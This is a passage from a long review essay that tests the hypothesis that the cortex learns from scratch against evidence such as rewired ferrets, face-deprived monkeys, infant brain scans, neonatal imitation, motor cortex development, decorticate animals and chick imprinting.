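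In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that the dividing cells that produce cortical neurons already carry a map of the future areas, which he called the protomap. Dennis O'Leary soon proposed an alternative, the protocortex, in which the early neocortex is much the same everywhere and fibres arriving from the thalamus determine which area each part becomes. Most researchers now accept parts of both proposals.

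A gradient can mark a patch of cortex's position and determine its inputs and mix of cells. Byrnes counts all of these as architecture, so the protomap would contradict him only if the gradient also gave the patch connections that could already do the area's job.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Ferrets are born so immature that fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the developing cortex. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT took advantage of this. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which damages the superior colliculus, one of the eye's normal targets, and cuts the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grow into the auditory thalamus. The surgery leaves the connections from there to the auditory cortex intact, so the auditory cortex develops while receiving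 signals from the eyes.

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) imaged the rewired auditory cortex of four ferrets. Its neurons were as sharply tuned to the angle of an edge as those in normal visual cortex, and neurons that preferred similar angles were grouped together. The map was less orderly than in visual cortex, with larger patches and a quarter as many pinwheels, the points around which all the preferred angles meet. The wiring had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 separate patches of connected cells, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex.

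Since the surgeons never touched the cortex, the altered signals must have reshaped its connections. The map might be coarser because the auditory cortex kept some of its own design, or only because the signal was poorer.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then asked what the animals perceived. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go one way for sounds and the other way for lights that reached the normal side. When a light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell apart stripes of different widths, but less sharply than normal.

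Destroying the visual thalamus made little difference to the ferrets' ability to detect lights on that side. Destroying the auditory cortex afterwards left them largely unable to detect those lights, though they still detected sounds. In their critical review *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) call this a powerful demonstration that the auditory cortex was responsible. But they point out that an animal doesn't need orientation tuning to detect a light, so nobody has shown that the ferrets used their new map. They conclude that the auditory cortex applied a generic operation to a new input, which is much the same explanation that Sur's group had offered. They consider it an open question whether the prefrontal cortex could have done the same.

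This explanation fits Byrnes's view, because cortical uniformity predicts a generic operation that works on any sense. The ferrets had also lived with the altered pathway since birth, so the rest of the brain had time to learn that activity in the auditory cortex coincided with lights. The experiment can't show how useful the generic operation was at the start. The simulations of mouse cortex suggest that some orientation tuning may appear without any learning.

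### Face areas in animals that have never seen a face

The fusiform face area, whose circuitry Zador suggests is innate, sits in nearly the same place in every adult. Macaques have similar face areas but aren't born with them. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* tracked how these areas emerged in four infants that saw plenty of faces, and scanned two of them extensively from ten days old.

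Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Scans showed no face areas, yet areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals. The experimenters later reviewed this work in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*.

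A ready-made face circuit should not have needed a year of practice. The circuit could have existed at first and then deteriorated from disuse, as orientation maps do in kittens after long deprivation. The scans came too late to rule this out, but it is less likely because normal infant macaques also start without face areas.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, according to *Face processing in animal models*. But the preference and the cortex's face areas may have different sources. Human newborns also prefer faces, and a crude detector outside the cortex could draw an infant's gaze to faces, giving the cortex the experience it needs to form face areas.

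People born blind have never seen a face, yet many of them seem to have a face area. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a review by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that feeling faces by hand activates the fusiform face area in people born blind, a result associated with Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020). In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained blind adults to recognize faces from sounds that encoded the shapes in a picture. The fusiform gyrus came to respond more strongly to faces than to other objects conveyed by sound, and its response depended on which way up the face was.

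So macaques that have never seen faces lack face areas, while people who have never seen anything still have face responses. The simplest explanation is that blind people do have experience of faces through touch, and Arbel and colleagues' volunteers had also been through a training course. If the region's connections make it good at analysing detailed shape, or link it to areas that deal with people, it could learn about faces from whichever sense provides the information. Xiao and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, in which areas inherit a type of computation and a set of long-range connections but aren't tied to a particular sense. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since the monkeys could presumably feel their own faces.

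Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from an artificial network's training set. The network still formed a group of face-selective units, though a less specialized one, and it had no significant trouble telling faces apart. As with the untrained networks of Baek and colleagues, face tuning can apparently be a by-product of something else. The monkeys may likewise have had scattered face-tuned neurons that a scanner couldn't pick out. But the monkeys lacked a concentrated face area, which seems to depend on seeing faces.

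### What two-month-olds' brains distinguish

Earlier scans of awake human infants found small regions on the underside of the brain that respond most to faces or to places. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, left out faces to test whether the cortex distinguishes more ordinary things. They showed infants 36 pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts, and got usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds.

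The researchers measured how similar the patterns of activity were for each pair of pictures. If the cortex groups things into categories, two cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a towel. Two cats also look alike, so they corrected for size, colour, elongation and compactness. After this correction, the high-level visual cortex still showed some category structure at two months. The division between living and non-living things was also present but weak, and its correlation with the brain data rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At all ages, the brain grouped rubber ducks with the animals. A region on the side of the brain that responds to objects in adults showed no reliable pattern at two months, although it is thought to handle an earlier stage of processing.

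This is the best evidence so far that the cortex sorts the world into categories early in life, but the infants were two months old and, by Byrnes's reckoning, had already been awake for well over two million seconds. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories quickly or are born with them, though they suspect a mixture. Their comparison with artificial networks slightly favours learning, because a network trained on photographs matched the infants' brains better than an untrained one, even when the training used no labels.

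The infants may also have had little use for the categories yet. Babies' looking behaviour doesn't reflect the difference between living and non-living things until about ten months. The finding would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis if newborns had the same patterns and acted on them.

### Language after early brain damage

In most adults, damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere causes lasting problems with speech or comprehension. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (2022), Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a large left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth with 12 healthy siblings.

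While the volunteers judged whether spoken sentences were true, all the siblings relied mainly on the left hemisphere, and 14 of the 15 stroke survivors relied mainly on the right. The other survivor had one of the two smallest strokes. The survivors understood complex sentences, including those with one clause embedded in another, as well as their siblings did. They did slightly worse on one very easy test, scoring 98% while their siblings scored 99.7%. Makin and Krakauer mention the same switch to the right in children after hemispherectomy, the removal or disconnection of one hemisphere.

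So no circuit found only in the left hemisphere is necessary for grammar. But language developed specifically in the mirror image of its usual location, even in people whose stroke had spared the front or back part of the left-hemisphere network. These right-hemisphere regions normally process the emotion in a voice, and they still did so in the stroke survivors, in patches partly separate from those that processed language. Signed languages use the same regions as spoken ones, so good connections to the ears and mouth can't be the only reason language develops where it does.

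Someone who believes in innate grammar circuits can reply that both hemispheres have them. Makin and Krakauer make a similar point about capacity. The right hemisphere takes part in language in healthy people too, and *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* finds that adults retain faint activity there, mirroring the left-hemisphere areas. Newport and colleagues think children can recover because both hemispheres still share the work in the first few years. On either account, the right hemisphere is not an arbitrary piece of cortex, so the experiment narrows down where language can develop but doesn't show whether the circuits there were useful before the child heard any speech.

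### Language in the visual cortex

The visual cortex offers a better test, because it can hardly have evolved for grammar. Xiao and colleagues review many studies showing that it responds to speech in people born blind. It responds more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and more to sentences with complicated syntax. Those with stronger responses do better on tests of syntax. Parts of the visual cortex also respond to mental arithmetic, especially when the sums are hard. These responses tend to be weaker or less specialized in people who lost their sight as adults.

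Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) conclude in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* that the same anatomical connections can develop into different functions depending on experience. The visual cortex receives many fibres from regions involved in language and reasoning. In sighted people, signals from the eyes presumably dominate, while in blind people the inputs from these regions have little competition.

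*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the starting point in 475 infants about two weeks old by measuring which brain regions' activity rises and falls together at rest. In sighted adults, activity in visual areas correlates more with activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in reasoning and planning. In blind adults, the opposite is true. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, and their primary visual cortex was in between. Vision therefore seems to produce part of the pattern seen in sighted adults.

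In the infants, however, the regions that respond to arithmetic in blind adults already had the strongest link to the prefrontal area for arithmetic. Comparing such small regions across infant and adult brains is error-prone, but if the result is right, wiring at birth influences which new function each part of the visual cortex takes on.

Blind people use visual cortex to read Braille, but this plasticity doesn't rule out an innate function. The finding therefore doesn't show that the neocortex is a blank slate at birth, though *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites it as support for that view.

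### Is any of this reorganization?

Makin and Krakauer deny that the cortex reorganizes at any age. By their definition, reorganization requires an area to receive a new input, perform a computation on it that the area doesn't perform in normal animals, and influence behaviour as a result. They argue that most of the famous cases involve only the strengthening of existing inputs and abilities.

One of their examples is the part of mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Each whisker has its own cluster of cells, and after a stroke destroyed one cluster, the neighbouring clusters seemed to take over its role. Closer study found no new cells responding to that whisker. Some neighbouring cells had always responded to it, and their responses grew stronger when experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it.

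They also cite cats born deaf, which are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. This advantage disappeared when experimenters cooled an area of auditory cortex that normally helps to locate sounds, but cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference. The first area therefore still helped to locate things, but by vision instead of hearing. The contrast with the rewired ferrets suggests that the primary auditory cortex can process visual signals, but only if someone routes them there.

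On blindness, they object that much of the evidence comes from brain scans, which can't show that the activity has any effect. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille. But these pulses did more harm than pulses over the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which is suspicious if the visual cortex is only assisting with touch. The effects of the pulses also spread to other parts of the brain.

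Xiao and colleagues accept the definition as a reasonable standard for reorganization in the strict sense. They reply that amplifying existing inputs doesn't explain why the visual cortex responds selectively to grammar, or more strongly to harder sums. This seems right, although a selective response doesn't prove that the area computes anything about grammar. The correlation with performance on syntax tests suggests that it might, but an experiment that could disrupt just one visual area would provide much stronger evidence.

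The dispute matters less for the learning-from-scratch hypothesis than its tone suggests. Makin and Krakauer compare injured or deprived brains with normal adult brains, and a capacity that was present before an injury may still have come from experience. For example, the right hemisphere of a healthy adult can process language, but that adult has been hearing language since infancy. Even if the cortex never reorganizes, its normal functions could still be learned.

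Makin and Krakauer's most relevant evidence comes from children who had dense cataracts removed as late as age 12. These children could see something immediately, and they experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. If they had never had any useful vision, some fairly sophisticated processing did not depend on visual learning. Makin and Krakauer admit that some light may have got through the cataracts, so they also cite an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity. But fish do most of their visual processing in the midbrain, where Byrnes expects innate circuits. The children's illusion remains a difficulty for him unless residual sight or some generic property of cortical circuits can explain it.

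### Innate biases that remain

Several areas seem to be biased toward particular functions before experience shapes them. Areas that respond to hands, bodies and scenes develop in the usual positions even in monkeys that never see a face, language stays within two mirror-image sets of regions, and some auditory areas in deaf cats are still used to locate things. Genes could produce all of these biases through the kinds of architecture that Byrnes allows. None of these experiments has shown that local connections can pick out faces or parse sentences before experience, which would go beyond what he allows. The categories in two-month-olds and the Ponzo illusion come closest to showing something like this, but both need testing in subjects with less visual experience.

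The same biases also weaken another part of the argument about values, Turner's inaccessibility argument, which depends on nobody being able to predict where a concept will end up. The neurons that encode one particular person may well be unpredictable, but the face area develops in a predictable place. Genes could therefore connect that patch of cortex to a reward circuit in advance, and ordinary experience would later teach it to respond to faces.

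## Human newborns and mammals without a working cortex

Newborns have had little time to learn, so they offer a good test of whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes's three checks still apply: whether newborns really have an ability, whether they could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it.

Babies do learn in the womb. Aslin, Fox and colleagues point out in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition* that newborns' sucking shows they remember their mother's voice from before birth. But the first check can be hard, even for a famous finding.

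### Do newborns imitate?

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies in their first weeks copy adults' gestures, such as sticking out the tongue. This was surprising because the baby has to match a tongue it can see with one it can't. Several theories of social development start from the idea that people are born with this link between other people's actions and their own. Some researchers attribute it to mirror neurons, cells in the cortex that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Byrnes found two respected books on child development that presented newborn imitation as a solid fact. He also mentions the rival explanation that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music.

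In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each age the infants saw nine human gestures, including a protruding tongue, an opening mouth, happy and sad faces, finger movements and sounds. They also saw two objects, a spoon poking out of a tube and an opening box. A baby that imitates should stick out its tongue more often at a tongue than at anything else. The babies did so more often at a tongue than at the objects, hand movements and sounds, but not significantly more often than at an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. They didn't reliably match any of the other eight gestures either. If Oostenbroek and colleagues had compared the tongue only with the opening mouth, as many earlier researchers did, they would have appeared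 to find imitation at one week and nine weeks.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concluded that people learn to imitate. Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in Oostenbroek's experiment. Each baby had to sit through 11 displays in a row and saw each one for 30 seconds at most. Some babies were drowsy, and one of the gestures was an "ee" sound, which newborns can't physically produce. Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data by comparing how often babies stuck out their tongues in response to a tongue with the average for the other ten displays. By this measure, the babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. The 25 babies who completed every test stuck out their tongues 0.75 times per 15 seconds in response to a tongue, and 0.41 times in response to the other displays.

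This average includes a spoon, a box and two hand gestures, so a baby that sticks out its tongue at any silent, moving face would pass the test without imitating anything. But Meltzoff and colleagues have a point that the original standard was harsh. It required babies to stick out their tongues significantly more at the tongue display than at every other display. They did so more at the tongue display in 39 of the 40 comparisons (ten displays at four ages), though the difference was often too small to be significant. There may therefore be a small effect specific to tongues.

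Pooling the published studies hasn't settled whether newborns imitate. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined 336 results from 26 papers. Several of the team had worked on the 2016 study. On average, babies made a gesture more often after seeing it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Results varied widely, however, and none of the 13 features of method that reviewers had proposed could explain why. Which research group had done the study did predict the result, and six of the 16 groups consistently found imitation. Imprecise studies also tended to report the largest effects, as you would expect if researchers had left small failed studies unpublished. Davis and colleagues accept that the successful groups might be doing something right that nobody has recorded.

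Researchers still report imitation in newborns. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, found that 42 babies no more than three days old copied tongue, head and finger movements. Nagy's group had found imitation before, so the result would be more persuasive if it came from a group that had previously failed to find it.

Even undeniable imitation would contradict the learning-from-scratch hypothesis only if the cortex produced it.

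### When the cortex starts to control movement

Psychologists can learn what a newborn perceives or knows only from its movements, such as where it looks or how it sucks. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that the cortex doesn't control any of these movements at birth. If so, newborns' behaviour can't reveal what knowledge their cortex contains.

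Their best evidence comes from rats. In an adult, neurons in the primary motor cortex fire before a movement, and stimulating them with a small current makes the animal move. A rat pup's motor cortex has connections to the spinal cord within days of birth, but doesn't start to produce movement until the pup is about 25 days old. Even then, stimulation produces only simple movements, like extending the wrist. More complex ones, such as grasping, appear by day 30, and the range of movements keeps growing until about day 60.

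Until then, the motor cortex works as a sensory area. At 20 days, its neurons fire after the limb has moved, in response to sensation from the movement. The red nucleus, in the midbrain, is already active before limb movements in one-week-old pups, and stimulating it moves the limb. *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* (Reid, Sattler and Dooley, 2026) reports that the motor cortex's responses become sharper as pups grow but still lag behind the red nucleus.

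The motor cortex may be learning during this time. An eight-day-old pup twitches hundreds of thousands of times a day in its sleep. The brainstem causes these twitches, and each one sends a signal back to the cortex about which part of the body moved. Blumberg and Adolph think this feedback helps build a sensory map of the body, which then becomes the basis for the map that controls movement. Retinal waves may play a similar role for the visual cortex.

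Kittens are nearly as mature at birth as human babies, but their motor cortex also develops late. Before 60 days of age, stimulating it produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested. By about 12 weeks, stimulation produced movement at about 67% of sites, as in adult cats.

Nobody can do these experiments on human babies, so Blumberg and Adolph estimate the timing from other species, citing a comparison of 18 mammals in which 271 developmental milestones, such as eye opening and the start of walking, came in much the same order. They suggest that the human cortex begins to control movement between three and six months after birth. Babies who have a stroke around the time of birth also show no immediate paralysis, whereas a similar stroke would often paralyse an adult. Their disabilities typically appear only after six months or more, as expected if the damaged area had no function before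 then.

Blumberg and Adolph give conflicting accounts of what happens when researchers stimulate newborns' motor cortex through the skull with magnetic pulses. In their first article, they write that the pulses make newborns move, but that this doesn't prove the cortex controls their everyday behaviour. In a later reply to critics, *Infant action and cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023), they write that the pulses activate newborns' arm muscles without producing movement. They cite some of the same research in both articles. The difference matters because they treat stimulation as the standard test in other animals.

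Critics focused on the eyes because so many infant studies measure looking. Aslin and colleagues object that Blumberg and Adolph have no direct evidence that the human infant cortex is disconnected from eye movements. They also point out that looking and brain activity agree closely. For example, estimates of how sharply infants see are similar whether they come from eye movements or from electrical signals in the visual cortex. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, suggest that the cortex's influence is weak at first and gradually grows. They add that the major cortical networks are organized much like an adult's in the first six months.

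Blumberg and Adolph found no studies in any species that stimulated the young cortex to see when it begins to move the eyes, so their case here is indirect. Connections from the primary visual cortex to neighbouring visual areas seem to develop only after four months. *Correlation between Early Visual Functions and Cognitive Outcome in Infants at Risk* also supports their case, reporting that newborns can fixate on and follow objects even when their cortex is damaged or malformed. A match between looking and brain activity doesn't show that the cortex is causing the looking. In rat pups, the motor cortex is active around the time of movements that it doesn't cause. A brain scanner is too slow to show which came first, so it would have wrongly suggested that the cortex caused them.

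The evidence is therefore strong for limbs and weaker for eyes. If Blumberg and Adolph are right about both, many supposed counterexamples to Byrnes's hypothesis fail, because the cortex can't be responsible for them. But genes could still have given the cortex knowledge that has no effect until its outputs begin to work. By then the infant has had months of experience, which makes it hard to tell innate knowledge from learned knowledge.

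### Why newborns look at faces

Within an hour of birth, babies turn towards faces more than towards other things. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, explained this with two mechanisms. CONSPEC contains some innate information about facial structure and makes newborns look at anything that fits it. CONLERN learns what members of the baby's own species look like, but doesn't influence where the baby looks until about two months of age. Later reviews describe a version of the theory in which CONSPEC lies beneath the cortex and CONLERN is in it.

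Research on imprinting in chicks inspired the theory, which fits Byrnes's division of the brain. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski have since reviewed two decades of further evidence on it.

Three dark squares arranged as an upside-down triangle, like two eyes and a mouth, are enough to attract newborns. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns also like other patterns with more elements at the top than at the bottom, but by three months they prefer only faces. Some researchers therefore doubt that newborns have a detector specifically for faces. A general preference for top-heavy patterns might be enough to draw them to faces, since few other things near a newborn are top-heavy.

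Some evidence suggests that a pathway outside the cortex is responsible for newborns' preference for faces. *Face processing in animal models* reports that people with damage to the visual cortex can retain some ability to process faces. The likely route runs through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, as *Fast Detector/First Responder* describes. But Aslin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Marco Buiatti and colleagues, who found electrical signals in newborns' brains that matched their preference for faces and attributed the signals to a cortical route. The cortex might just be receiving the result of processing elsewhere, and random wiring can also produce some face tuning, at least in artificial networks. If the cortex turned out to be directing the baby's gaze, that would be a problem for Byrnes.

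Newborns also prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, which they can only have learned since birth. The two-process theory doesn't easily explain this preference. Either the cortical learning system influences gaze well before two months, or a system outside the cortex can also learn individual faces. Byrnes could easily accept the first explanation, since it only requires the cortex to learn quickly. Some studies also report preferences for open eyes, direct gaze and attractive faces. If these are real and unlearned, the innate detector must respond to more than an arrangement of three dark squares.

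### Animals and children without a cortex

Removing a newborn animal's cortex shows more directly what the rest of the brain can do. In a 2007 article on consciousness, the neuroscientist Björn Merker drew on decades of such experiments. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play-fight with other rats. Cats that lose it as newborns can grow up to feed and groom themselves, find their way around by sight and care for kittens. Animals can therefore play and care for young without a cortex, even though both might seem to need some understanding of another animal.

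The effects depend on how much cortex is destroyed. In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton reported that hamsters without a neocortex from birth still played, hoarded food and mothered their pups. When the researchers also destroyed cortex near the midline, including part of the hippocampus, the hamsters didn't develop play and were worse mothers. Byrnes counts these regions as cortex too. The lesions can't show whether they contribute something innate to play and mothering or learn something that these behaviours need.

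Merker also described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, usually because of damage before birth. These children have severe disabilities and don't learn to speak. But Merker, who spent a week with several of them and their families, found them awake and responsive. They smiled and laughed, cried when upset, and reacted differently to familiar people and strangers. Some had favourite tunes or toys.

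Most of these children have some remnants of cortex, which might explain part of what they can do. Merker thought the remnants were probably not the main explanation, partly because the children often hear better than they see, even though visual cortex is more likely to survive than auditory cortex. The children's pleasure and distress suggest that much of what produces emotion lies outside the cortex, as Byrnes's account of values requires. But the children must have learned their preferences for particular people and tunes, so some learning about the social world is possible with little or no cortex.

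This learning doesn't necessarily happen in the brainstem, because an operation that removes only the cortex leaves the striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes also believes learn from scratch. A cat that finds its way around without a cortex might be relying on either of them. These experiments therefore show that many useful behaviours don't require the cortex, but they don't show that the behaviours are innate or that the Steering Subsystem produces them.

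They also don't show what the cortex does when it is present. An intact rat might have innate cortical circuits that influence how it plays, and brainstem circuits that can produce play without them. Removing the cortex would then leave play largely unimpaired, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the cortex contributes nothing to it.

An experiment on adult rats by Risa Kawai and colleagues (2015) shows how such a conclusion can be misleading. Rats that had learned to press a lever in a precisely timed pattern could still do it after losing their motor cortex, but rats that lost it before training couldn't learn the skill. The motor cortex seems to have helped train other parts of the brain, which then took over. Operating on newborns avoids this problem, because the cortex has had little time to train other parts of the brain, but the developing brain may compensate for the loss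 in ways that an intact brain never needs to.

### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge holds that people are born with a few specialized systems for understanding things such as objects, agents, number and places. The object system represents objects as solid, connected things that move along continuous paths and affect each other by contact. The agent system represents agents as having goals and acting efficiently to achieve them.

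Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies grew bored, they saw a complete rod and two short pieces, both without the block. They looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had assumed the visible ends belonged to one object and found the pieces new. When other researchers gave newborns a similar test, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only separate pieces. A later study found that newborns could connect the pieces when the motion was easier to see. So the ability may be present very early, but learning could still explain much of its development between birth and four months.

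Newborns' sense of number is harder to attribute to learning. Blumberg and Adolph describe an experiment in which newborns heard syllables repeated either four or 12 times and then saw pictures of four or 12 objects. The newborns looked longer at the picture with the matching number. Untrained artificial networks can distinguish pictures with different numbers of dots, but that ability falls far short of matching a number of sounds to a number of objects. By three months, a part of the parietal cortex that handles number in adults responds when the number of objects in a picture changes. Spelke's supporters could take this as a sign that the innate system is in the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph think it more likely that some structure beneath the cortex produces the looking behaviour and passes its results to the cortex.

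The evidence about moral judgment is much weaker. In one study, six- and ten-month-olds watched a shape with eyes help another shape up a hill, while a third pushed it back down. The infants were more likely to reach for the helper. Researchers later reported a similar preference in where three-month-olds looked, and some concluded that humans have an innate moral core. In 2024, however, a large collaboration between infant laboratories repeated the reaching test and found no preference for the helper.

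Blumberg and Adolph argue that if infants' early abilities come from beneath the cortex, they can't be continuous with adult thought, which depends on the cortex. Liu and colleagues reply that adults also use structures beneath the cortex when they think about number or categorize what they see. The objection seems fair because an innate system could continue to work in adults alongside what the cortex has learned.

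Core knowledge, like the rationalism of Laurence and Margolis, conflicts with Byrnes's hypothesis only if it is present and already useful in the newborn cortex. But an innate system anywhere in the brain would matter for the argument about values. If genes supply a detector for agents or their goals, they can connect it to reward without a mechanism for locating a learned concept of a person in the cortex. Innate circuits could then use more than tastes, flinches and a face-like pattern of three dark squares, which would make it easier to explain why nearly everyone comes to care about other people.

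## Animals that behave competently soon after birth or hatching

Foals usually stand within an hour or two of birth, and chicks walk and peck on their first day. Biologists call such species precocial, and species with helpless newborns, such as mice and humans, altricial. A foal has had almost no time to practise before its first steps, but those steps refute the learning-from-scratch hypothesis only if they depend on the cortex, striatum or cerebellum, and only if that part of the brain had not already learned what it needed in the womb.

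Birds have no six-layered neocortex, but their pallium functions similarly and counts as cortex in Byrnes's broad sense. According to *Two subsystems*, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 51% of a chicken's brain and 87% of a human's. So a larger share of a chick's brain than of a human's is outside the parts that supposedly learn from scratch.

### Standing up and running away

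Nobody seems to have traced the circuit behind a foal's first steps. In cats, the spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking, and a cat can walk on a treadmill after surgeons disconnect its brainstem from its cortex and striatum. If horses are similar, a foal may not need its cortex to walk.

The cerebellum is harder to rule out. In some calves, a viral infection in the womb leaves the cerebellum underdeveloped, and many of these calves can't stand or walk properly from birth. The virus can damage other parts of the brain too, and losing the cerebellum might disrupt the brainstem even if the cerebellum had not yet learned anything. Still, these cases suggest that a healthy newborn calf already relies on its cerebellum. If so, Byrnes would have to say that the cerebellum had learned something about the legs from the calf's movements in the womb, which is possible but untested.

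Researchers know much more about how mice escape from a looming shadow. In the usual experiment, a dark disc grows on a screen above the mouse, as if a hawk were diving, and the mouse runs for shelter or freezes. Signals go from the retina to the superior colliculus, which passes them to another part of the midbrain that triggers the escape. Laboratory mice respond this way even though they have never seen a hawk. Byrnes points out that it makes sense to build in a response when a single mistake could be fatal, because the animal may not survive to learn from it.

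Learning could influence the response, because the mice in these experiments are usually adults with weeks of visual experience, and their visual cortex also sends fibres to the superior colliculus. But the direct route through the midbrain fits Byrnes's account well.

### Does a chick learn to peck inside the egg?

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, considered pecking an instinct that needs at most a little time to mature. Daniel Lehrman, whose critique led Turner to think it less likely that genes can reach learned concepts, based his reply on the work of the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo. Kuo had watched chick embryos through openings in the eggshell. In Kuo's account, the embryo's head rests on its chest, so each heartbeat pushes the head up and down. Later the embryo nods by itself, opening its beak and swallowing as it does. By the time it hatches, it has practised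 all the parts of a peck.

Lehrman objected more broadly that calling a behaviour innate "adds nothing to an understanding of the developmental process involved", a line Turner quotes in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. People who call a behaviour innate tend to stop looking for its causes.

Lorenz answered that every bird embryo has a beating heart, yet newly hatched songbirds gape for food and ducklings dabble. Heartbeats alone can't explain why chicks peck rather than gape or dabble. Later embryologists, including Viktor Hamburger, found that the early movements of chick embryos start in the nervous system and don't need a sensation to trigger them. This makes it unlikely that chicks learn to peck from their heartbeat, but an embryo could still learn by practicing movements it produces itself, as rat pups may learn from their twitches.

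None of these observations identified the part of the brain that controls pecking, so we can learn little about the pallium from this dispute. If the brainstem controls pecking, Byrnes can accept either side's account. But Kuo was right that an animal has a history before it hatches, and this matters for every experiment on newborns.

### How much happens before birth

Rats and guinea pigs are both rodents, but a rat is born after about three weeks in the womb and a guinea pig after nine or ten. The newborn rat is blind and almost naked, and its eyes open about two weeks later. The newborn guinea pig has fur and open eyes and can run within hours. Developmental milestones come in much the same order across mammals, as the comparison of 18 species found, but birth comes much later in that order for the guinea pig. Researchers who compare newborns of the two species are therefore comparing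 brains at very different stages.

Longer development in the womb or egg gives an animal more time to learn from spontaneous activity, twitches and sounds, but it also gives genes more time to build circuits. The competence of precocial newborns therefore isn't evidence for either side without knowing what happened before birth or hatching.

Birds can get some visual stimulation in the egg. Because of how a chick embryo lies, light through the shell stimulates one eye more than the other. In *The effect of prenatal sensory stimulation on the parvalbumin neurons in entopallium*, Morandi-Raikova (2026) reports that chicks from eggs kept in the light had a higher density of one type of neuron in the visual areas of the left hemisphere. Researchers can exclude such effects by incubating eggs in the dark, but this doesn't stop the embryo's own activity.

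### What chicks prefer and what they learn

Soon after hatching, a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object, usually its mother, and follows it. This is called filial imprinting. Douglas Spalding first described it, and Lorenz later made it famous. If there is no hen, a chick will imprint on almost anything, including a shape on a computer screen, so genes don't specify the object of its attachment in detail.

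But chicks have preferences before they imprint. According to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, they favour red things, things that start moving by themselves, face-like patterns and groups of dots that move like a walking animal. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave chicks a choice between a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, and a box covered with scrambled pieces of one. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* reports that the chicks preferred the intact bird, and that the arrangement of its head and neck mattered most. Giorgio Vallortigara's group has since studied many of these preferences in chicks with no visual experience.

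The learned memory and the unlearned preferences seem to involve different brain regions. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) finds compelling evidence that the chick stores its memory of the object in the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), part of the pallium. A separate region matters for imprinting on sounds. The preference for hen-like shapes involves the nucleus taeniae, part of the bird's amygdala. Neurons in this nucleus respond more to a hen than to a scrambled one. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* compares the nucleus to the medial amygdala of mammals. The preference for lifelike motion involves the lateral septum, deep in the forebrain.

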